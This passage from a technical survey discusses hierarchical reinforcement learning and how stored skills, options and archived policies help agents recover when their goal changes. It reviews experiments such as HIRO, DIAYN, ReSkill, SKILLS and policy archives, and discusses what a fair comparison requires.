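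### Subgoals and a moving target

A goal-conditioned policy can also serve as an agent's low-level controller. A high-level policy picks a subgoal every so many steps, and the controller tries to reach it. If the task changes, the controller can reach nearby positions as before, and only the choice of subgoals should need relearning.

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built such an agent, called HIRO, for the simulated ant. The high level's output g is a desired change in the position of the ant's body and limbs. The low level receives a reward of

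r = −‖s + g − s′‖

where s is the current position and s′ the next one, so it does better the closer it gets to the place the high level asked for. This reward is available from the first step, long before the ant has found anything that the task itself rewards.

The two levels have to learn at the same time, which makes learning harder for the high level. Early in training, it might command a four-metre move when the low level can barely walk and covers only one metre. The replay buffer records that this command produced a one-metre move and no reward. Once the low level has learned to walk, the same command would take the ant all the way to the reward, so a high level that learns from the outdated record will undervalue a good command. This resembles a change of dynamics, since the same high-level action has different results as training goes on.

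HIRO corrects the old records by replacing each original request with one that would make the current low level take the recorded actions. In the example, the new request would be for about one metre, so the record becomes true again. Finding the best request exactly would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm compares ten candidates: the original, the movement that actually happened, and eight random variations on that movement. It keeps the one that brings the current low level's actions closest to the recorded ones.

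A simpler method, hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), always replaces the subgoal with the state the agent reached. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that this lets the high level learn as if the levels below it were already perfect, because the recorded subgoal is always one they reached. The high level's target therefore does not shift. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) objects that the new labels fit the old low-level policy rather than the current one. Given the same subgoal, the current policy might take a different route or stop somewhere else.

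Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on four tasks, with ten runs each. Its best policies reached the end of a maze in 99% of attempts, got past a movable block in 92%, and crossed a chasm by pushing a block into it in 66%. A flat policy made almost no progress on any task. Without the correction, the two-level agent did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the two with blocks.

They also tried to remove the moving target altogether by training the low level to reach random positions for two million steps, then freezing it and training only the high level. This worked better than the full method when the ant had to gather apples and avoid bombs, a task that needs much the same movements throughout. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, because different stages of the route need different movements and the frozen controller couldn't learn them. Training skills in advance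 and then fixing them involves the same trade-off. However, none of these tests changed the goal after training.

*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* includes a goal change and handles the moving target with learning rates instead of relabelling. The low level takes larger learning steps than the high level, and the gap widens as training continues, so the low level always has time to catch up. For small worlds with finitely many states, the paper proves that both levels converge to their best values if the agent never stops exploring but chooses its best-valued actions more and more often. In the experiments, a somewhat faster high level sped up learning, but one that was too fast kept the agent from finding the best policy.

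With Feudal Q-learning, a pretrained agent learned a second goal in 21% fewer episodes than an untrained copy. The agent could turn or step forward in a grid with walls, and for the second goal the experimenters moved the rewarded tile to another room. After the tile moved, the low level stopped exploring while the high level kept trying different subgoals. The pretrained agent also ended with a higher reward, and its results varied less between runs.

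The paper suggests that the low level kept its ability to reach subgoals. That is plausible, but confirming it would require testing an agent that keeps its low level and starts with a new high level. The pretrained high level still held values for the old goal, which may have reduced the benefit of pretraining. The experiment also didn't test a flat Q-learning agent on the same change.

The earlier training lasted 5,000 episodes, far more than the 1,804 it saved, but the agent had learned the first goal after about 886. If training had stopped there and transferred equally well, learning both goals would have taken about 900 fewer episodes than learning the second alone from scratch.

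### Skills learned without a reward

Subgoals are places to reach, and some useful skills are hard to describe that way. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let an agent develop its own skills before it has any task. A well-known method, DIAYN (2018, short for "diversity is all you need"), gives the agent a randomly chosen skill number z. The agent learns to behave so that z can be worked out from the states it visits. A second network predicts z from those states, and the agent earns reward when the prediction is good.

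Formally, DIAYN and related methods maximise the mutual information between skills and states:

I(s; z) = E_z [D(ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s))]

Here ρ(s|z) is the share of time that skill z spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and ρ(s) is the average of these shares over all skills. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are the same. If two skills spend all their time in the same states, the objective is 0. If each stays in a different room, the objective is ln 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for two skills.

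When a task arrives, a high-level policy can learn to choose z instead of individual moves, or the agent can try every skill, keep the one that earns the most reward and fine-tune it. Both approaches depend on the skills covering what the task needs. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) prove in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that the skills do not, in general, provide this coverage.

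They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in each state. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's value is the average of the states' rewards, weighted by these shares. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and corners. For any such reward, at least one corner is a best policy, and every corner is best for some reward.

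Maximising the mutual information puts every skill at a corner, as far as possible from the average of the skills. Each skill is therefore the best policy for some goal. But all the skills must lie at the same distance from the average, so except in unusual symmetrical cases, there can be at most as many different skills as there are states, and any extra skills are duplicates.

The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. The four-room grid has 104 cells and four moves, so it has at most 104 skills and at most about 4 × 10⁶² corners. Many of those corners won't exist in a real grid, but the rest still far outnumber the skills. So an agent that can only pick the best of its skills will do worse than it could on a great many goals.

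Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a more favourable result about the average of the skills. Maximising the mutual information pushes the skills apart, which moves their average as close as possible to the policy furthest from it. Suppose an agent can stay in any one of three rooms and has one skill for each. The average of these skills spends a third of its time in each room, and its divergence from staying in any single room is ln 3, or 1.10. An agent trained only for the first room might spend 98% of its time there and 1% in each of the others. Its divergence is only 0.02 for the first room but 4.6 for either of the others. The average is therefore a better starting point if the goal could be in any room, although the specialist is better if the goal stays in the first.

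The theorem adds two quantities, the reward the agent still misses after adapting and its divergence from its starting point. Averaged skills minimize this sum for the worst possible reward function, but not necessarily for a typical one. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can move directly from one distribution of states to another. Real agents have to collect data, estimate gradients and change network weights, so they may find the same move difficult. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of learning somewhat unrealistic. They also assume that different skills share no weights, which is rarely true in practice.

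### Correcting skills that don't quite fit

Demonstrations are another source of skills, and they too leave gaps. In *Residual Skill Policies*, Rana, Xu and colleagues (2022) recorded a simulated robot arm as simple hand-written programs made it push or grasp a block on an empty table. They cut the recordings into random ten-step pieces. One network learned to compress each piece into four numbers, and another learned to reconstruct the actions from those numbers and the current state. The high-level policy then acts by choosing four numbers every ten steps.

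Most combinations of four numbers produce a skill that is useless in the current situation, such as a grasp when no block is near. A third network therefore learns from the recordings which skills the programs tended to use in each state, and steers the high level towards them. In the first 20,000 steps on a new task, the agent moved an object in 45% of steps with this guidance, 9% when it explored the skills without guidance, and 0.6% when it added random noise to single movements.

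The method, called ReSkill, deals with missing motions by adding a correction to every action:

a = a′ + δa

The action a′ comes from the frozen skill, and δa comes from a low-level policy that learns on the new task. If a skill pushes the block at a speed that suits an ordinary table, the correction can soften the push on a slippery one. Rana and colleagues phase the correction in over the first 20,000 steps, since an untrained network's random output would disrupt the skills before the high level had learned to use them. The correction also brings back the moving target, because the effect of choosing a skill changes as the low-level policy learns. They therefore train both levels with PPO, which doesn't reuse old experience.

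The tests used four tasks that the original programs couldn't solve: pushing a block on a slippery surface, placing it in a tray, stacking it on a larger block, and pulling an unfamiliar object across a bumpy table with a hook. Stacking requires the gripper to rise above the larger block, which the programs never made it do. The goal changed along with the objects in the stacking and tray tasks, while only the friction changed in the pushing task.

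PPO, SAC and HAC learned nothing on any of the four tasks when trained from scratch. A method that used skills without corrections learned quickly on two of them but levelled off at a lower performance than ReSkill. ReSkill also ended at a lower performance without the correction, and it couldn't learn to stack at all without guidance towards relevant skills. The experiments used five simulated runs per task. ReSkill still needed too many attempts for Rana and colleagues to try it on a real robot. They also didn't test how much the correction can compensate when a task is very different from the demonstrations.

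### Using skills only to gather experience

A correction keeps the old skill in the final behaviour, whereas *SKILLS* (Vezzani, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) uses old skills to collect data and learns the final policy separately. A scheduler picks either one of several frozen skills or the new policy, and decides how many steps to run it for. The new policy learns from all the resulting experience, using a method designed for data gathered by other policies. In one run, the scheduler soon dropped the skills that were irrelevant to the task, began to use the new policy regularly after about 2,000 episodes, and eventually ran it more than any of the skills.

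The division of labour protects the old skills, because their weights stay fixed. It also keeps those skills from limiting the final policy. When the task was to stack one block on another, the new policy alone did better than the scheduler, even though the scheduler could also use the new policy.

Most of the tests used a simulated arm and three blocks. The robot learned to lift a block, stack it on another, build a pyramid and make a tower of three, using its solutions to easier tasks as skills for the harder ones. It received a reward only when it succeeded. The robot and the blocks stayed the same while the reward changed, so these tests come close to changing only the goal.

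Vezzani and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning of the old skills and with distillation, in which the new policy learns partly by imitating them. The outcome depended heavily on which skills the agents started with:

| Skills and task | Skill scheduler | Fine-tuning and distillation |
|---|---|---|
| One nearly perfect skill, stacking | learned | learned about as well |
| One skill, scoring a goal under new dynamics | learned | the best did about as well |
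| Several imperfect skills, stacking | learned | learned nothing |
| Only irrelevant skills, block tasks | learned nothing | not reported |

With one nearly perfect skill, the old policy already put the green block on the yellow one and only failed to move the gripper away, so every method could finish the task. With several partial skills, the agent received no reward until it combined them, which the other methods never managed to do.

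The main reason appears to be how long the agent sticks with each skill. For example, if a task needs 50 steps of reaching followed by 50 steps of grasping, an agent that picks one of seven skills at random every 50 steps will get the right pair once in 49 attempts on average. If it picks again at every step, it will practically never reach and then grasp for long enough. A version of the scheduler that had to choose again at every step failed in the same way as fine-tuning and distillation, so the old skills helped mainly by making exploration more effective. This help is less necessary when the reward gives useful feedback throughout the task.

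Vezzani and colleagues tested five fixed skill durations, from 10 to 200 steps in episodes of 600. The best duration differed from task to task, and on the tower of three blocks every fixed duration did worse than letting the scheduler choose. The method still worked with many irrelevant or duplicate skills on the easier tasks, but on the tower extra skills lowered performance, probably because they gave the scheduler more combinations to search.

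## When reusing skills beats learning afresh

Vezzani and colleagues' scheduler far outperformed fine-tuning when its skills suited the task, but learned nothing when they were irrelevant. Most experiments fall between these extremes, where it is easy to credit skills with gains that have other causes. Agents with skills often explore differently, reuse more stored data or start with a fresh high-level policy, and each of these can speed up learning by itself.

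### What a fair test compares

Suppose an agent with stored skills learns to reach a new goal in 200 episodes. The table gives invented figures for four agents without stored skills on the same goal.

| Agent | Episodes needed | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | 400 | Whether the earlier training helped at all |
| Fine-tuning | 800 | Whether separate skills do better than continuing to train one network |
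| Same earlier training, network reset when the goal changes | 380 | Whether the gain comes from discarding old values and damaged weights |
| Learning from scratch, exploring as widely as the agent with skills | 220 | Whether the gain comes from exploration |

The skills themselves saved about 20 episodes, compared with the 220 needed by an agent that explores as widely but has no skills. The agent with skills is four times as fast as a fine-tuned agent, but the fine-tuned agent suffers from negative transfer, and resetting its network would remove most of the difference.

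A fair test of recovery from a goal change also has to meet four other conditions:

- The walls, objects and physics stay the same, so that only the reward changes.
- The new goals played no part in making the skills.
- The report of the test states whether the agent is told that its goal has changed.
- The comparison counts the experience and computing that went into the skills.

None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions, and researchers most often leave out the last one. If acquiring the skills takes C episodes, and a new goal takes S episodes from scratch and R with skills, the skills save as many episodes as they took to acquire after C / (S − R) goals. In the Feudal Q-learning experiment, 5,000 episodes of earlier training saved 1,804 episodes on the next goal. If each new goal saved as many, the total savings would exceed the training on the third. Klissarov and colleagues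 also count computation, because an agent can often take fewer steps in the world by calculating more between them.

Skills can also carry a cost that never ends. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) restates a result that Fruit and Lazaric proved in 2017 about an agent that acts only through a fixed set of options. The agent's regret is the total reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Over T steps,

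regret = regret from learning to choose among the options + T × (g − g′)

where g is the reward per step under the best policy, and g′ is the reward per step under the best policy that the options can express. Suppose g is 0.050 and g′ is 0.045. An agent with single moves loses 500 in reward before it has learned a goal, while an agent with options loses only 100. The agent with options starts 400 ahead but then gives up 0.005 at every step, so the other agent catches up after 80,000 steps. If the goal changes every 20,000 steps, however, the imprecise options cost only 100 per goal. The agent with options then loses 200 on each goal and the agent with single moves loses 500. Slightly wrong skills are therefore worth more to an agent whose goals change often.

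Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, which needs a push and a jiggle. If the agent can also choose single moves, it can learn to open that door too, so the skill no longer causes a lasting loss in performance. But the extra choices can slow learning.

### Repeated parts

Reusing skills helps most when the same sub-problem recurs. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much an agent can gain from such repetition. They divide an environment into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and call two parts equivalent if their states match one to one, with the same transition probabilities and rewards. M is the number of states in the largest part, counting its exits, and K is the number of different kinds of part.

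Their agent learns by posterior sampling. Before each episode, it draws one model of the environment that is plausible given its data, works out the best policy for that model and follows it. For an agent that knows nothing about the structure, an earlier bound on the regret grows in proportion to

|S| √(|A| T)

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and T the number of episodes. If the agent knows from the start how the environment divides and which parts are equivalent, M√K takes the place of |S|.

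Suppose a cleaning robot works in a building of 20 rooms, each with 25 cells and two exits, so there are 500 states and M is 27. If there are only two kinds of room, M√K is about 38, and replacing 500 with 38 makes the bound 13 times smaller. If all 20 rooms are different, M√K is 121, and the bound is still four times smaller because the robot knows that a move can only lead to a cell in the same room or just outside it. The bound on average regret per episode shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so with two kinds of room the robot needs only about 1/170 as many episodes to guarantee the same average regret. These are upper limits on the regret, so the real saving could be smaller.

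Equivalent rooms must have the same rewards, so a room that contains the goal is not equivalent to an empty room of the same shape. Moving the goal therefore changes which rooms are equivalent. Everything the robot has learned about empty rooms still holds, but it has to find out which room now contains the goal. The analysis assumes that the agent already knows this, which it would not after an unannounced goal change.

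Wen and colleagues also study planning with a known model. Their planner first solves each kind of room separately for a few sets of values at the exits. It then treats each solution as an option and chooses among the options only at the exits. In the building with two kinds of room, using two sets of exit values for each kind, this takes about 400,000 basic calculations, compared with 27 million for planning over single moves. After a goal change, the options for empty rooms would remain usable. But if the chosen exit values don't lead to the best routes, the robot loses a little reward in every episode, much as in Fruit and Lazaric's result.

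### Harder tasks

In practice, rooms are rarely identical, and a skill that refers to particular cells of one grid is useless in another. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by what each short sequence of actions is predicted to lead to, such as picking up a key or passing through a door. If a key lies one step to the left in two different buildings, that part of the description is the same in both, and a skill for fetching keys can work in either. The research dates from 2018 to 2021.

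The main test used 100 randomly generated tasks, each a chain of two to five rooms. To leave a room, the agent must open a lock, and in about a third of the rooms it must first find a key. Vereecken and colleagues learned four options from solutions to other tasks in the set, then compared a learner that could use these options with one that had only single moves.

The options did not improve learning in two-room tasks, but they helped more as the number of rooms grew. In five-room tasks, only the agent with these options earned a positive average return. It also beat an agent whose options used an earlier team's hand-designed description of the surroundings.

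Options save more attempts on longer tasks. Suppose they raise the chance of getting through a room by trial and error from 10% to 50%. With two rooms, the average number of attempts needed for the first success falls from 100 to 4, a modest saving that the extra choices could cancel out. With five rooms, the average falls from 100,000 to 32.

Options learned only from two-room tasks did almost as well on longer chains as options learned from chains of that length. A designer may therefore be able to train skills on short tasks, where learning is quick, and reuse them on tasks that are too hard to learn directly.

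Having more skills, or more detailed ones, did not always help. In a second set of tasks, the agent had to collect materials in a four-by-four grid and craft a hammer. One learned option sped up learning, and adding more helped until the gain levelled off. Describing states by the outcomes of three-action sequences worked best. Four-action sequences did worse, which Vereecken and colleagues think is because finer descriptions split the data among more distinct states.

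The agent without options learned each task from scratch, so the comparison shows positive transfer. It doesn't show that options are better than fine-tuning or a reset network, because the experiments included neither. The layouts also differed between tasks, so the dynamics changed as well as the goal. Vereecken and colleagues don't count the training needed to learn the options, arguing that it is spread over more tasks with every reuse. That is fair, since they reused the options on many tasks, but they don't calculate how many tasks it would take to make up for that training.

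### Twenty-four new goals in the four-room grid

Garcia, Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Learning Reusable Options for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to changing only the goal. They made 30 tasks in a four-room grid of 40 by 40 cells, each with its own start and goal but the same walls. An agent first solved six of the tasks by Q-learning. The method then learned options from one successful route for each of the six, aiming to make those routes probable and to have the agent make as few separate choices as possible. It added options one at a time, was set to stop when another option improved the result by less than 10%, and ended up with four.

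On the other 24 tasks, Q-learning with these options learned much faster than Q-learning with single moves. Two earlier kinds of option, from option-critic and from a method that analyses how the states connect, did not reach the best policy on the new tasks, although both had the same six training tasks. Garcia and colleagues suggest that these options mostly lead from room to room. When the rooms are this large, an agent in the right room may start an option that takes it out again before it finds the goal. In a smaller version of the grid, they found no clear difference between their options and the others, so the better skills had an advantage only when the task was hard, as in the chains of rooms.

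The learning curves include only the episodes on the new tasks, so they leave out the six training tasks. If each training task took as many episodes as learning a new task from scratch, the options would make up for their training once they saved a quarter of the episodes usually needed on each of the 24 new tasks (6 / 24). With only two new tasks, they would have to save three times the episodes usually needed on each, which is impossible.

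Each new task also began with new value estimates for choosing among the options, so the agent never had to unlearn a preference for an old goal. The experiment is good evidence that skills can give a new high-level policy a head start, but it provides little evidence of how fast an agent that still has its old preferences would recover.

Garcia and colleagues ran a second test on the Atari games *Breakout* and *Amidar*. The learned options sped up early training, and one *Breakout* option specialised in catching the ball after it bounced off the left wall. The tasks differed in how many frames passed after each action, how many random moves came before play began and how large the rewards were. Scaling the rewards leaves the best policy the same, so the goal did not really change between tasks.

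### How options can slow the search for a goal

Even perfect skills can make an agent learn more slowly. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) gave a Q-learning agent in the four-room grid an option for reaching each of the four doorways, in addition to its single moves. The agent could start each option from almost anywhere, and each followed the best route. The goal was near the far corner of the south-east room, at least five steps from any doorway.

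This agent learned more slowly than one without options. Before it has found the goal, all its estimates are 0, so it chooses at random among four moves and about four options. Each move has a probability of about 1/8 instead of 1/4, which makes any particular sequence of five moves about 32 times less likely. Whenever the agent chooses an option, it walks back to a doorway and loses its progress into the room.

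Sutton and colleagues' agents, which had both doorway options and single moves, did well in a similar grid. Those agents had two options in each room instead of four, which makes a run of five single moves about 8 times less likely than without options. This may explain part of the difference.

Jong and colleagues found two ways to avoid the harm. In one, the agent received the options only after 20 episodes, when it already had some idea of where the goal was. In the other, the agent had them from the start but could not use them in the room that contained the goal. Both agents learned faster than an agent without options.

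Neither remedy would work unchanged after the goal moves. An agent that received its options long ago would still have them, and its estimates would no longer point towards the reward. A ban on options in the goal's room would apply to the wrong room. To help its recovery, the agent would need to notice when a room looks promising and switch to single moves there.

Jong and colleagues also found that optimistic starting estimates removed both the harm and the benefit of using options. One agent had no options, another learned its options as it went, and a third had perfect ones, including an option that led straight to the goal. All three learned at the same speed. An optimistic agent has to try each alternative before ruling it out, so the agents with options still had to try the single moves.

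Options did help when they replaced single moves instead of adding to them. One agent could use only doorway options until it reached the south-east room, and only single moves inside that room. It learned very quickly because it rarely had to make decisions in the other three rooms, but its designer had told it which room mattered. Jong and colleagues conclude that an agent could gain this advantage by itself only by generalising from past experience, for instance by learning from several empty rooms that it can pass through the next one.

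Jong and colleagues also questioned earlier demonstrations of option discovery. Agents in those experiments usually learned their options by replaying stored experience. When Jong and colleagues gave another agent the same number of replay updates without creating any options, its performance improved just as much. Many of the earlier gains may therefore have come from replay rather than options. All these experiments used one fixed goal, so they test whether options speed up learning, not whether options carry over to a new goal.

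### How much of the gain is exploration

Hierarchy has shown larger advantages with neural networks and harder tasks. HIRO, the two-level agent that sets movement targets for a simulated ant, solved tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for the reason in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four such tasks. The ant had to get through a U-shaped corridor, push a block out of its way, push a small block to a target, or push a small block to a target in a maze.

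HIRO's high level normally picks a new target every ten steps, so it learns from ten-step stretches of experience, and the ant keeps moving towards one target for ten steps while it explores. Nachum and colleagues varied these two lengths separately. Learning from stretches longer than one step was important on two tasks, but increasing the length further made no consistent difference. Keeping a target longer during exploration tended to help on three of the four tasks. However, even an agent that picked a new target at every step often made some progress, so how long the agent keeps each target doesn't fully explain the advantage over flat agents.

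They then trained a flat "shadow" agent entirely on experience that a hierarchical agent had collected. The shadow agent also updated its estimates towards the sum of three actual rewards plus the estimated value of the state after them, which spreads information about a reward faster than one-step updates do. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks, the exception being the U-shaped corridor. So on most of these tasks, the two-level structure helped mainly by collecting good data, and made little difference to learning once that data was available.

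Nachum and colleagues then gave flat agents new exploration strategies modelled on those of hierarchical agents. The flat agents became competitive with the hierarchical ones, and the strategies were much simpler to implement. Liu and Jing later found that a single option with random actions can match eight options without them, which also suggests that better exploration can make up for a lack of hierarchy.

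The ant had to learn each task from the beginning, so the study doesn't measure how much skills learned for one goal help with another. It does give a strong reason to compare skills with a flat agent that explores well. Skills could still be useful if they mainly help with exploration. An agent that has settled on its old goal has almost stopped exploring, and a stored skill may be one of the most efficient ways to get it moving across the environment again. An experiment could compare an agent that uses stored skills with one that uses a general exploration strategy, giving both the same number of steps after the goal moves.

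### Choosing which policy to reuse

An old policy can help with one new task and hold the agent back on another. In Ahn and colleagues' 780 two-task runs, the harm depended on which task came first. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, 2026) describe a similar pattern in an experiment by Wołczyk and colleagues. SAC normally explores at random at the start of each new task. When it explored with policies from earlier tasks instead, it learned new tasks faster on average, but the benefit varied between pairs of tasks.

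Suppose that starting from an old policy saves a million training steps on half of the new tasks and adds a million on the other half. An agent that always reuses the policy gains nothing on average. An agent that first tries both the old policy and a fresh network, then continues with the better one, saves an average of 500,000 steps per task, minus the steps spent on the trials. The value of a store of skills therefore depends on how quickly the agent can tell which of them fit the new task.

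Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, built a method around this choice. After PPO has learned a task, the method makes many copies of the policy with small changes to the weights and tests each one. It stores a few hundred that still perform well but behave differently from one another. When the next task begins, it picks a small group of stored policies with widely different behaviour, from any earlier task, and trains each briefly. It then discards those that do clearly worse than the best and continues with the one that recovers fastest among the rest.

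The tasks were grid worlds in which an agent receives a written mission and must navigate, pick up objects, unlock doors and move clutter out of the way. The agents went through five kinds of task and later returned to them. Layouts and objects changed along with the missions, so the goal wasn't the only thing that changed. Lillo and Cheney set the target for each task at 90% of the best success rate that an agent trained from scratch reached on average. The table gives the results over 20 runs.

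| Agent | Starting point for each task | Average success (%) | Steps to reach the target on return (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | New network | 37 | 7.75 |
| One stored policy per task | The stored policy on a return visit, otherwise a new network | 53 | 5.49 |
| Fine-tuning | Network from the previous task | 59 | 6.55 |
| Shrink and Perturb | Previous network with smaller weights and added noise | 59 | 6.30 |
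| Policy archive | Best match among many stored policies | 71 | 3.35 |

The archive had the highest success rate and the shortest recovery. Its lead over a single stored policy in average success is much larger than the uncertainty in either figure. The evidence on recovery speed is weaker because the 95% intervals for the archive and fine-tuning overlap, each extending about two million steps on either side.

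Fine-tuning did better than learning from scratch here, unlike in many of the experiments on simulated robots. Lillo and Cheney arranged the tasks so that later ones build on the movements of earlier ones, which favours any method that keeps old knowledge. They also tested what they call a reset version of fine-tuning, but it cleared only the optimiser's running averages and the most recent experience. Because it kept the old network, it is not the reset comparison that a fair test needs.

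The archive did not prevent forgetting. On tasks it had learned, its performance later fell by about 63% on average, while the agent with one stored policy per task lost almost nothing. The archive did learn more tasks to begin with and relearn them faster, but it still reached the target on only half of the tasks during their first training.

To test whether storing one policy per task is enough, Lillo and Cheney compared stored policies that did nearly equally well on an old task. In 35.5% of the pairs of old and new tasks, the policy that was best on the old task was not the best starting point for the new one. This figure may be somewhat too high because they used the same test scores to pick the best starting policy and to measure its advantage, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck.

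Storing policies was not enough either. The method compares behaviours using a separate network that turns each recorded episode into a list of numbers. As this network keeps learning, its output for the same episode changes, so old and new policies can no longer be compared. Lillo and Cheney therefore train it to keep its output stable for some reference episodes, and recalculate the numbers for every stored policy after each task. A version without these steps averaged 51% success, about the same as storing one policy per task.

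The gains require 30% more computing time than fine-tuning and about 53 gigabytes of memory. The method also chooses only among old policies, so if none of them suits a new task, it cannot choose a fresh network instead. An approach like Reset and Distill has the advantage in that case. The successor-feature guarantee reflects the same limit, since it weakens as the new goal moves away from the nearest stored one.

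### Reuse over one continuing lifetime

All the methods in this section learn in separate stages. An agent practises, the experimenters extract or store its skills, and a new task begins with a clear signal. Outside the laboratory, an agent might have to do all of this in one uninterrupted run, with no signal that the goal has changed.

Meinert and colleagues reviewed work on this problem and listed ten properties that such an agent should have. It should learn without task labels, resets or a separate training phase, keep useful abilities while staying able to learn, and work within fixed limits on memory and computing. It should also acquire skills before any reward depends on them, predict the results of its actions, and combine skills into plans. The others concern how the agent organises its computation, what it chooses to observe, how long it remembers, and how it weighs one outcome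 against another.

An old experiment with rats could serve as a model for testing skills acquired without a reward. Rats that had explored a maze without food improved abruptly when food appeared, and soon did almost as well as rats that had received food from the start. The first group's knowledge of the maze did not show until they had a use for it. A similar test of an artificial agent would need a matched agent without the earlier experience for comparison, because a fast learner might improve quickly after a goal change even without skills to draw on.

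Some experiments combine several of the ten properties. In one, the agent PT-DQN learned during a single run while the rewards for different objects changed on an unannounced schedule. It values each action by summing two estimates, one that changes slowly and stores what stays true across goals, and one that adapts quickly to the current goal. The experiment comes very close to changing only the goal, without warning, but PT-DQN learns values and has no separate skills to recombine. LiSP plans with learned skills, and simulated robots using it kept going without resets while their target speed changed. However, it started with recorded data, and it had access to the reward function, so it didn't have to discover the new goal.

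Meinert and colleagues chose their examples selectively, and five of the nine researchers work for the company FractalBrain. They also propose their own benchmark, which gives them some interest in finding a gap. They accept that existing methods may fully achieve some of the ten properties individually, but they know of no published evaluation in which a single agent shows all ten.
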